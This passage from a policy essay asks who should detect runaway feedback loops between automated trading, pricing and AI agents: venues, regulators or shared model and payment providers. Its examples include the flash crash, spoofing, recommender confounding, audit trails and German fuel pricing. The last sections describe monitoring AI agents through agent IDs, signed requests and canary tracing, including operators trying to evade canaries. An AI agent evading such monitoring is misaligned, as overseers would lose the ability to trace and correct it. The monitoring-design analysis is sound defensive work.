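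The regulators' staffs had published a preliminary report two days earlier but did not release their full findings until 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). Those findings placed an automated selling program, which ran on CME's own exchange, near the start of the chain of events. The official explanation came nearly five months after the pause, which had taken effect within milliseconds.

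Part of the disagreement came from people looking at different numbers. CME Group compared the range of E-mini prices with that of SPY and found the E-mini steadier. Duffy noted that for most of the hour the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was as narrow as the exchange allowed. Both may be right, but neither measures how many buyers remained. The joint report used a figure that CME also had, the number of outstanding buy orders, which had fallen almost to zero.

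The size of the market also made the crash hard to explain fully. Duffy reported that over 9,000 user IDs were active in the hour of the crash, and a graph of interactions between that many accounts has about 81 million possible arrows. A venue could simplify the graph by grouping similar accounts, as Kirilenko and colleagues did, but it would need some idea of which groups mattered.

It isn't certain that the five-second pause caused the recovery either. In a January 2016 draft of another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that reports of SPY trades began reaching the public feed later and later at about the time of the steep fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those trades as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and come back when the labels explained the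 discrepancy. Aldrich and his colleagues call this idea preliminary, and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. With only one such crash to study, we can't tell from the timing what caused the recovery. Still, a cascade of stop orders was under way when the exchange stopped matching trades, and the cascade did not resume afterwards, so I think the pause deserves some credit.

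### The dispute over the cause

In 2015, US authorities named a second suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in the United Kingdom. In 2016 he admitted to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed large sell orders several price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that they almost never traded. On the day of the crash, it ran for over four hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but sold only 81 contracts. At the end, its orders made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders.

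The court order states that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. It required him to pay over $38 million. In the criminal case, a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the leniency to his extraordinary help in identifying other cheats.

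Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order in the visible book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that imbalances far from the current price, like those Sarao's orders created, had almost no bearing on what the price did next. He also cancelled his orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. They think the nervous market and the Waddell & Reed sales are enough to explain the crash.

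The case that Sarao did not cause the crash is strong but incomplete, because researchers don't have the other firms' algorithms and can't rerun the afternoon without him. Aldrich and colleagues concede that his orders could have mattered if some programs monitored imbalances deep in the order book and withdrew because of them. They add that in such a fragile market, any of millions of actions might have set off the fall. A venue therefore has reason to watch how strongly the market reacts to ordinary orders, and to put less effort into guessing which order will trigger a fall.

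Sarao's history also suggests that a venue may not act on what it sees. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015) reports that exchanges in the US and Europe had noticed his large, quickly cancelled orders several times in 2009 and 2010. CME contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had placed before the market opened, and sent him a letter dated 6 May 2010 reminding him that such orders must be genuine.

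The best evidence that the exchange is well placed to notice runaway feedback comes from Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the 2010 Flash Crash. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings followed price changes in the same way during the crash as in the three days before it. A firm that compared its program's behaviour with what was normal for that program might therefore have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the programs' combined behaviour. Together, the high-frequency traders and the slower market makers never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Each firm knew its own small limit, but the public order book does not identify traders, so only someone with account-level records could add the limits up.

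### Loops that run through a recommender

A stock exchange matches orders and mostly stays out of the trading. A video site or online shop also decides what people see, so it is part of the feedback loop it would be watching.

*T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommenders, describes a problem called algorithmic confounding. The direct feedback loop between a recommender and its users' clicks leads the system to treat its own past choices as evidence of what people like.

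Suppose a platform has two equally good videos and by chance gives one of them 52% of the showings. Viewers click on both at the same rate, so that video also gets 52% of the clicks. If the platform divides the next showings in proportion to clicks, the video's share stays at 52%. If the platform favours popular videos more strongly, by raising each click count to the power of 1.5, the share grows to 65% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Each round multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two videos' showings by 1.5, so the gain is 1.5.

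The platform is well placed to prevent this because it knows how often it showed each video. Dividing clicks by showings gives both videos the same score. An outsider who sees only the view counts can't make that correction.

Allison Chaney and colleagues studied a richer version in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Their simulated users knew their own preferences only imperfectly and were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The researchers compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained repeatedly on choices they had influenced. Retraining made users behave more alike than they would have if everyone had received the items that suited them best, with no corresponding benefit to them.

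That result depends partly on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated what share of the items either user chose were chosen by both. They picked the pairs using the recommender's estimate of people's tastes, which changes whenever the system retrains. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) used much the same simulation but paired users by their true preferences, which are stable. It did not reproduce the finding that every recommender made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. A platform that monitors itself would face the same choice of measure, and could pick the one that gave the more favorable result.

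More recently, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of real Amazon purchases to simulate how several recommendation algorithms would change buying over time. Individual customers bought a wider variety of products, but the variety bought across all customers shrank, and demand concentrated on a few popular items. With some algorithms, customers' purchases also became steadily more alike.

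These trends can coexist. Suppose ten people each buy novels by a single author, and each has a different author. A recommender then leads all ten to read the same three bestselling authors instead. Each person's reading is now more varied, but the number of authors with any readers has dropped from ten to three. None of the ten would have reason to complain, and an author whose sales had vanished would not know why. The shop could see the change in its sales totals. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the recommenders, so their results do not establish how Amazon's own system behaves.

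Other operators join these loops through automated tools. YouTube lets creators test up to three thumbnail images for a video and keeps the one that earns the most watch time. A creator's software can then make the next batch in the winner's style, while YouTube's recommender learns from how viewers respond to the winning thumbnails. Thousands of creators may be doing this at once, each able to see only their own tests, while YouTube can see all of them.

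The way runaway growth could happen is clearer in advertising. Advertisers can set Google's bidding software to aim for a chosen share of the top position on a results page. If two rivals each aim for 60% on the same searches, they can't both succeed. The one that falls short raises its bid, which leaves the other short, and the bids climb until one advertiser reaches its maximum bid or runs out of budget. Google would have both sets of bids and could easily detect the contest. It would also earn more from each click as the bids rose.

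### Platforms that profit from a loop

The last point is the main objection to relying on venues. Exchanges have a similar conflict of interest. CME charges fees on each contract, and on the day of the flash crash customers traded 5.7 million of the main E-mini contracts, compared with a daily average of about 2.2 million in 2009. But a five-second pause costs an exchange very little, and a reputation for disorderly markets could cost it a great deal, so in this case the incentives probably favour pausing. They are less reassuring when a loop is slow, profitable and hard for customers to notice.

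The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of exploiting such a loop. Its antitrust complaint of September 2023 describes an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, that predicted for which products other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase. Amazon allegedly raised those prices and kept them high once the rivals had matched them. The FTC says this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off at times when it expected more outside attention, and later switched it back on.

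Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterised Nessie, and that the tool was meant to stop its automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. Amazon says the project ran for a few years on some of its products, did not work as intended, and ended years ago. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

The FTC says Amazon found out which rivals would follow its price increases and used their reactions to raise prices. Amazon says it noticed a downward spiral and tried to limit how far prices fell. On either account, Amazon could recognise loops between its pricing software and other firms' software, and thought them important enough to build a tool for. The allegation concerns Amazon as a retailer setting its own prices, not as the operator of a marketplace for other sellers. But Amazon is both, so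 a duty on marketplace operators to watch for loops would fall on a firm with a stake in some of them.

Tomašev and colleagues warn of a related danger in their own proposal. Monitoring a whole market requires some central infrastructure, and a powerful company or a group of agents that captured it could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

### Letting outsiders check

Supporters of the venue's role can reply that the platform need not be the only one watching. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. Researchers who pass stricter vetting can request internal data through a national regulator.

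Public data would have been enough to study the fly book, since Eisen needed only the listed prices. Studying recommender loops usually requires internal data, especially the record of what the platform showed to whom. For either kind of data, the research must concern what the law calls systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The law does not explicitly include runaway prices, but a researcher could argue that they threaten consumer protection, which it counts among those rights.

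The vetted route to platform data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if supplying the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it could easily make that argument about a recommender's inner workings. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access. By the end of that year, enforcement had produced better evidence of platforms' resistance than of what researchers could learn from their internal records.

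Even good data access would help more with slow loops than with fast ones. If a recommender narrows what people buy over several months, researchers have time to apply for data, receive it and study it. Something like the flash crash would be over long before a vetted researcher got the data. Outside checks are therefore less useful for giving early warning than for finding out whether a platform's own monitoring works and whether the platform ignores loops that make it money.

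### Where there is no venue

All these arguments assume that a venue exists and that the loop stays inside it. The flash crash spread from one exchange to many others within seconds, and US regulators later ordered a Consolidated Audit Trail to combine records from the venues that trade shares. Tomašev and colleagues address the problem by keeping agents inside a controlled market, cut off from the open internet except through monitored channels. They recognise that this limits the agents' usefulness, because an agent's economic value comes from its effects on the outside world.

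Operators may prefer to let their agents deal with other agents directly. On open networks, as Reid and colleagues point out, no platform sits between the agents, so there is none to take on the duty of watching.

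## The view that public authorities should watch across markets

A public authority can order each operator to hand over its records, so it does not need a platform between the agents. It is also the only party that can demand records from every exchange and marketplace in its jurisdiction. Competitors risk breaking the law if they show one another their pricing rules, but they can safely show them to a regulator. The regulator also earns nothing extra when trading speeds up or bids rise.

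Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking forum in Sintra, that financial authorities must now ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour that results from firms' use of models. Authorities have long asked only whether each firm can use its models well. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in stressed markets, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their operators or public policy intended. No firm can check for this alone, since the outcome depends on what other firms' agents do. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, takes a similar view. It predicts that risks will move from harm within one firm "towards system-wide harms" as firms and consumers delegate more, though it finds no need to rush to write rules.

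Suppose the same share trades on two exchanges. A $1 fall on either one leads to a further fall of 70 cents there in the next round, and arbitrage lowers the price on the other exchange by 50 cents. If both prices drop by $1 together, each drops by another $1.20 in the next round, the same gain as in the three-seller example. Each exchange would see its price falling faster and faster, but could trace only 70 cents of each $1.20 to its own order book. The rest would look like a reaction to bad news from outside. An authority with both sets of records could trace the other 50 cents to the second exchange, and from there partly back to the first. Either exchange could end the fall by halting trading, because the gain on the one still open would be only 0.7, but neither would have much reason to know that.

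### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The nearest thing to such a record is the US Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the flash crash of 2010. The SEC proposed the audit trail three weeks after the crash, adopted the rule in 2012, and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

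The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains how the system works. Exchanges and brokers report each time a firm originates, receives, sends on, changes, cancels or executes an order. Each firm gives the order its own identifier. A central processor then matches each firm's record of sending the order with the next firm's record of receiving it, and gives the whole chain a single number. A coded customer number connects the orders that one customer places through different brokers.

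Regulators still use an older system alongside it, electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades. That system would miss much of what matters in a runaway loop, because an order that a trader cancels produces no trade to record. In the flash crash, buy orders had almost disappeared before the steepest part of the fall.

Firms must report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators can see the raw records by 8 a.m. on the second day after trading, and a corrected and linked version by 8 a.m. on the sixth. On this timetable, the 2010 investigators could have had linked share data in little more than a week, though they would still have had to analyze it.

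Early warning depends on how many times the loop repeats before the record arrives. If the gain is g, each round takes a time t, and the record arrives after a delay d, the disturbance grows by a factor of g^(d/t) before anyone can look. The fly book's loop took a day per round and had a gain of about 1.2684, so over six days the price would have grown by a factor of 1.2684⁶, or about 4.2, which would still have left plenty of time to act. Agents that react once a second complete 1,800 rounds in half an hour, so the audit trail is useful only for explaining what they did.

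It may also put fast events in the wrong order. The SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one firm's clock were 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, a reaction that took five milliseconds could appear in the record before its cause. An exchange's own records largely avoid this problem because the exchange timestamps every order it receives.

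The SEC's audit trail also leaves out futures, where the flash crash began. If the same crash happened today, the audit trail would contain no record of it until the selling reached the share market.

### Paying for the record and limiting what it holds

In 2016, the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Volume accounts for much of the difference. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly comparable, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.61 per million events, less than half the $3.82 implied by the original forecast. In these automated markets, the median number of US options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

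Cuts have brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, partly by reducing how much data is kept. The exchanges are now allowed to delete most data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. Investigators of a sudden crash will rarely need the older records, but anyone studying how a market's gain had drifted over a decade would need them.

Privacy has been equally contentious. The original plan would have collected investors' social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and most of the remaining personal details in 2025, and made these changes permanent in January 2026. The American Securities Association, a trade group, still calls the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

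Finding a loop requires a stable code for each customer, but not the customer's name. The exchanges have also asked for comments on abolishing the codes to save money. Without them, a fund that sold through four brokers would look like four smaller sellers, and a map of who reacts to whom would include three traders who don't exist. Brokers have objected too, because regulators would have to send them more requests for information.

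The industry has also fought over how the audit trail is funded. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding model after Citadel Securities and a trade group sued. The main reason, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A two-year interim model divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged the funding in court again in March 2026, and a separate suit disputes the SEC's power to require the audit trail.

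On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or its contractor, and Congress would fund the system. According to Randall, the change is meant to save more than $100 million a year. Legis1 lists Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among the firms that had supported public funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 and the SEC has set no date for a final rule, so the old arrangement remains in place for now.

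Public money would end the quarrel about fees, but the record would then depend on Congress continuing to fund it. How much access the exchanges would keep is also unsettled. Nasdaq and Cboe want all exchanges to have equal access, and an exchange that could see orders on other venues might notice a loop between venues before the SEC did.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government bond market had no comparable audit trail on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news explained the swing during those twelve minutes. Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level.

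The Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC shared responsibility for the market or closely related ones. Their staffs published a joint report in July 2015, nine months after the event. They had collected account-level records from CME, where Treasury futures trade, and from the electronic platforms on which dealers and automated trading firms traded the bonds. They had no such records for trades between dealers and their customers, so the analysis left out a large part of the market.

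The available records showed that automated trading firms accounted for more than half of the volume. As prices moved faster, banks' dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and at times offered almost nothing for sale. Automated firms kept quoting narrow gaps, but for smaller amounts. Each response protects the firm that makes it, but together they leave fewer orders in the market, so the next trade moves the price further and gives firms another reason to offer less. That could be a runaway loop, but the report did not identify one and concluded that no single cause was apparent.

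The missing customer trades may have shown what triggered the move. But the staffs had good records of trading on the platforms, where the move was most visible, and still could not identify a trigger. A complete record would have saved them months of collecting data, but it might not have revealed the cause.

US brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, since July 2017, and large banks began reporting theirs in September 2022. These reports cover completed trades, not orders, so if the events of October 2014 happened again, investigators would still have to go back to the platforms for the order data.

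### What German petrol prices revealed

Germany has one of the world's most complete records of petrol prices, which change much less often than share prices. Since 2013, every petrol station there has had to report each price change for diesel and the two main grades of petrol within five minutes. The reports go to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority. The unit passes the prices of roughly 15,000 stations to apps and websites that help drivers find cheap fuel.

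Five minutes is short compared with the time the loop takes. If stations took an hour to respond to one another and the gain were 1.2, the gap between prices and their normal level would grow by only about 1.5% before the authority had the data.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues used these records for *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which they circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but stations did not announce when they adopted it. The economists therefore tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time.

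A station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its profits, such as a new competitor, so comparing the margins of adopters and other stations would not have isolated the software's effect. The economists therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from adoption by other stations of the same brand, because a head office's decision to roll out software across the country has little to do with local conditions.

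Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, and the roughly 36% increase mentioned earlier comes from these cases. The 2020 version of the study put the rise at 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted, and at about 9% for adopters on average. The increases took about a year to appear, which suggests that the software gradually learned not to undercut rivals.

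This case is good evidence that an authority's records can expose an interaction between agents without access to anyone's code. But the Cartel Office had the prices from the start, and outside economists made the discovery about three years after the software spread, so the case is weaker evidence that the authority will notice. The pattern the economists found was also closer to collusion than to a runaway loop.

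The same data could reveal a runaway loop much faster than any one seller's records. By the earlier calculation, a seller in a market of five would need about 10,000 observations to tell a reaction strength of 1.1 from 1, which would take about 27 years at one a day. An authority with prices from 1,000 similar five-station markets would collect that many in ten days.

However, the result would be an average, which could easily hide one market with a gain of 1.3 among hundreds with gains of 0.9. The authority also can't change prices at random, as a seller can, so stations that all react to the oil price may appear to be following one another. Subtracting the national average removes most of that effect, but it also hides any real loop that covers the whole country.

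Publishing the price record can strengthen the reactions it was meant to expose, because rivals' software can read it too. Fernando Luco found in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019) that margins rose by about a tenth when Chile began to publish station prices online in 2012. Ralf Dewenter and colleagues found that the launch of Germany's unit raised prices, whereas Felix Montag and colleagues found that it reduced margins. A supervisor could avoid the problem by collecting prices in real time and publishing them later, but drivers could then no longer use apps to compare current prices.

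In April 2026, after a sharp rise in fuel prices, Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while still letting them cut prices at any time. An upward loop can therefore complete only one round a day. But if every station raises its price at noon, the time of an increase no longer shows who is following whom. Austria has had a similar rule for years.

### Counting agents

In finance, most official monitoring of AI agents relies on surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series that the Bank runs with the FCA. The 86% adoption figure in Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, covers AI of all kinds and is up from 75% in the Bank's 2024 survey and 58% in 2022.

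Agents with even conditional autonomy are much less common. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions.

These figures help in judging how urgent the problem is. Few UK financial firms could currently take part in a trading loop between highly autonomous AI agents, though this doesn't apply to simpler trading algorithms like those in the flash crash. But a survey of adoption can't reveal a loop. If two banks both report agents with conditional autonomy, their answers would not show whether one bank's agent reacts to the other's. A future survey could include questions about which outside prices or messages each agent responds to, how quickly and how strongly. Many firms could probably answer the first two questions, and even rough answers would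 help the Bank decide where to look for loops.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, has the same limitation on a larger scale. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption found that most authorities were at an early stage, and suggested indicators for risks such as dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets. These indicators could show that many firms had become exposed to the same shock, but they would not show whether one firm's response was feeding another's. In June 2026, the Board opened a consultation on sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

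The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, comes closer to the question. It notes that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Its most concrete example of amplification, however, is the familiar feedback of forced selling by hedge funds. Many funds had borrowed heavily to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and when they reduced their positions, they helped to push French yields up. The Bank attributes its account to "market intelligence", a term that usually covers what traders and investors tell its staff. Such conversations work reasonably well when people make the decisions, but a trader whose agent reacted to another firm's agent may have nothing to tell the Bank.

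### Asking what happens in the second round

The Bank of England has also tried a method that could detect a loop before it happens. Breeden described it as a stress simulation with several rounds, in which market participants learn of one another's actions and respond. The Bank ran one, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. In the first round, each firm described how it would react to a sudden market shock. The Bank combined the answers, worked out how those actions would change market conditions, and asked the firms to respond again.

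This is close to a direct measurement of gain. If firms would sell £10 billion of bonds in response to the first shock and £12 billion more in response to the effect of those sales, the shock is growing, whereas a second figure of £4 billion would mean it is dying out. The exercise also uncovered plans that looked sensible individually but could not all succeed, which became clear only when the Bank compared them. Some firms expected to borrow more from banks in the crisis than the banks were willing to lend.

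The method has serious limits for automated agents. The exercise took well over a year, and the firms' answers came from managers. A manager may not know what a trading agent would do on the third day of a crisis, and an update to the underlying model could make even a correct answer outdated.

Breeden wants AI to change how central banks do this work. Authorities might build a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact, or use agents to combine many kinds of data and suggest what could go wrong. The Bank is already testing simulated traders with other central banks in a project called Logos. A simulation using firms' actual agents would be more convincing, but the firms would have to provide them, and suppliers own many of the underlying models.

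Breeden's formula calls for containing a loop as well as observing it. To contain one, an authority needs the power to act quickly across firms, perhaps with a market-wide kill switch, a possibility Breeden raised.

### Waiting for someone to report an incident

Outside finance, authorities are more likely to learn about AI failures from incident reports. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The report is usually due within 15 days of the provider or operator becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

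Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers little yet because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Even then, the duty will cover runaway loops poorly. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include securities trading or ordinary retail pricing, so neither the flash crash nor the fly book's price spiral would qualify. An incident must also involve death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

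The definition refers to the malfunction of "an AI system", in the singular, or to an incident involving one. It includes harm that the system causes indirectly, so it could cover some feedback loops. But the provider reports once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. In a market of a hundred sellers, removing any one seller barely changes the loop's gain, so each provider could honestly conclude that the harm would have happened without its system. The authority might then receive no reports about an event to which a hundred systems contributed.

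It would help if providers reported harm whenever their system was active in a market where an abnormal event occurred, whether or not they thought the system was a cause. The authority could then look for reports that shared a time and a market. However, it would also receive many reports about systems that had nothing to do with the problem.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, separately requires financial firms in the EU to report major technology incidents. This reporting duty covers events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. It would probably not apply to an agent that works as its operator intended, even if the agent helps drive a feedback loop.

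The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a definition that fits better. It counts an event as an AI incident if "one or more AI systems" lead to harm, directly or indirectly. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news reports from around the world, so it does not depend on a provider admitting responsibility. But a loop appears in the monitor only if journalists have heard of it and recognised that AI was involved. Coverage can also come late, as when CNN covered the fly book after its price had fallen from $23 million to about $100. The monitor is better for estimating which kinds of harm are common than for detecting harm in progress, and it will undercount harm spread thinly over many people.

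### Borders and markets without a supervisor

An authority's power to demand records usually ends at its border, but loops can easily cross borders. Sarao traded on a Chicago exchange from the United Kingdom, and the two countries had to cooperate to bring him to court. Such cooperation suits an investigation that lasts years much better than a loop that lasts minutes, particularly if each country's data uses its own customer codes and arrives on its own timetable. Breeden called for authorities to build cooperation before a crisis, through bodies such as the Financial Stability Board and the G7. Neither body keeps an order-by-order record of the world's markets, and the American experience suggests that governments would argue for years over who should pay for one and who could read it.

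The larger gap is in markets that have no supervisor of this kind. Share trading and German fuel have detailed official records because legislators thought those markets important enough to require them, and both are unusually easy to record. A share has the same identity on every exchange, and a litre of diesel differs little between stations. An online marketplace may list millions of products under inconsistent descriptions, with delivery charges and discounts that vary by customer. Competition authorities can demand such data for an investigation, but they normally begin with a suspicion of wrongdoing, which a runaway loop between two innocent booksellers would not give them.

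When agents exchange messages or services rather than set prices, it's often unclear which authority would ask for records. A shopping agent that overwhelms a company's service desk might concern a consumer regulator, a communications regulator, a data protection authority or none of them. An authority with the power to demand records also needs to know whom to ask, and on an open network such as Moltbook it often wouldn't.

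## The view that shared service providers should watch

Operators on an open network may be unknown to regulators and to one another, but many are customers of the same few companies. Their agents may use the same company's language model, pay through the same card network, find tools in the same registry and run on the same host's computers. These shared service providers keep records on customers who don't know one another, whether or not the customers' agents meet on a platform.

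*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using such records. A company that runs a model for its customers handles every input and output, so it can check them as they pass. A vast number of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. Chan and colleagues suggested that a monitor could track which agents had dealt with one another and raise an alarm when a measure of their joint activity, such as the correlation between their price changes, passed a threshold.

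A provider can also stop more agents than any one operator can. In the earlier example of 100 sellers with a reaction strength of 1.2, 17 sellers had to withdraw to bring the gain below one. Those 17 would struggle to find one another and agree to act. A model company that served all 17 could stop them by itself, since an agent would normally keep its last price when its model stops responding.

Moltbook provides some evidence that this kind of control works. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 40 days of activity there. The agents ran on their owners' machines, but every 30 minutes they downloaded a file of instructions from Moltbook and followed it. After Moltbook redesigned the file in March 2026, the number of posts per day halved. Hard limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately, while gentle advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect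 until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the file. One company could therefore slow a very large number of agents without contacting their owners.

### What each provider's records contain

| Provider | What its records contain | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The text and data sent to the model, and its replies, including any action it requests | What the action led other agents to do, unless the result comes back as a later input |
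| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time, and the agent's identity if it has its own credential | Why the agent bought, and which offers it refused |
| Tool registry | The tools on offer, downloads, and calls that pass through the registry | What happened after a call, and tools that firms build privately |
| Web host or cloud company | Computing power used, and the volume and timing of traffic | Usually the content and purpose of the traffic |

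Each of these providers would have had different evidence about the fly book. A payment network would have recorded nothing, because nobody bought a copy at $23 million. A registry might have recorded two customers using a price-setting tool once a day, which is normal. A model company that served both booksellers would have had both pricing rules and both sets of prices, and could have calculated the feedback loop's gain on the first day.

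The provider would have needed both booksellers as customers, though. Suppose a model company serves 40% of agents and operators choose their suppliers independently. It then serves both agents in 16% of two-agent loops and all three in 6.4% of three-agent loops. In most other loops it serves only some of the agents. When it serves only one, it knows little more than that agent's operator does.

A provider's records also leave out the effects of what agents do, and this gap matters as much as the missing customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that passes a harmful prompt to another company's agent. The first agent's provider has a record of the message but not of the damage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem throughout the AI supply chain. Developers know their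 models' weaknesses and customers know how the models will be used, but neither has the other's knowledge, probably because of commercial confidentiality.

### Tying an agent to its operator

Combining records from several providers requires a way to tell which records concern the same agent. Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID, a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent. Two customers' agents would have different IDs even if they used the same model. An ID could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which might otherwise look like separate participants.

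An agent's ID becomes more useful when someone can trace it to a person or company. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for checking an operator's legal identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. Drivers can report a car's number plate without learning the owner's name, which stays in a registry. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' operators and release them only for good reason, such as legal action.

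*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* recommended in 2024 that governments support identifiers, including ones that show which developer is accountable. The developer's name is not enough to identify the operators in a feedback loop, because thousands of operators may use one developer's model.

Since then, engineers have made the most progress on signing web requests. The operator creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. Meunier (2025) explained in a message to web-standards engineers that the published key sits at a standard web location, and that a new header called Signature-Agent helps the receiving site find it. The site then uses the published key to check the signature, which an impostor can't forge without the private key.

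*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the full protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator can declare an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A site could then notice an agent that sends requests far faster than its operator declared, but not a loop like the fly book's, in which each agent acted once a day.

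Another method needs no registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where a troublesome agent will read it. If the agent uses a hosted model, the canary passes through the model vendor's systems, and the vendor can search for it and find the customer's account. In tests on real agents, canaries made of exact phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. For operators who do try, the paper proposes canaries based on a passage's meaning, which survive paraphrasing.

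A canary might help trace a loop. If a vendor found the same phrase in one customer's traffic, then another's, then the first's again, it would have good evidence that messages were circulating. This would work much less well for pricing agents, which read a page of text but may send out only a number.

### How many people were behind Moltbook's agents

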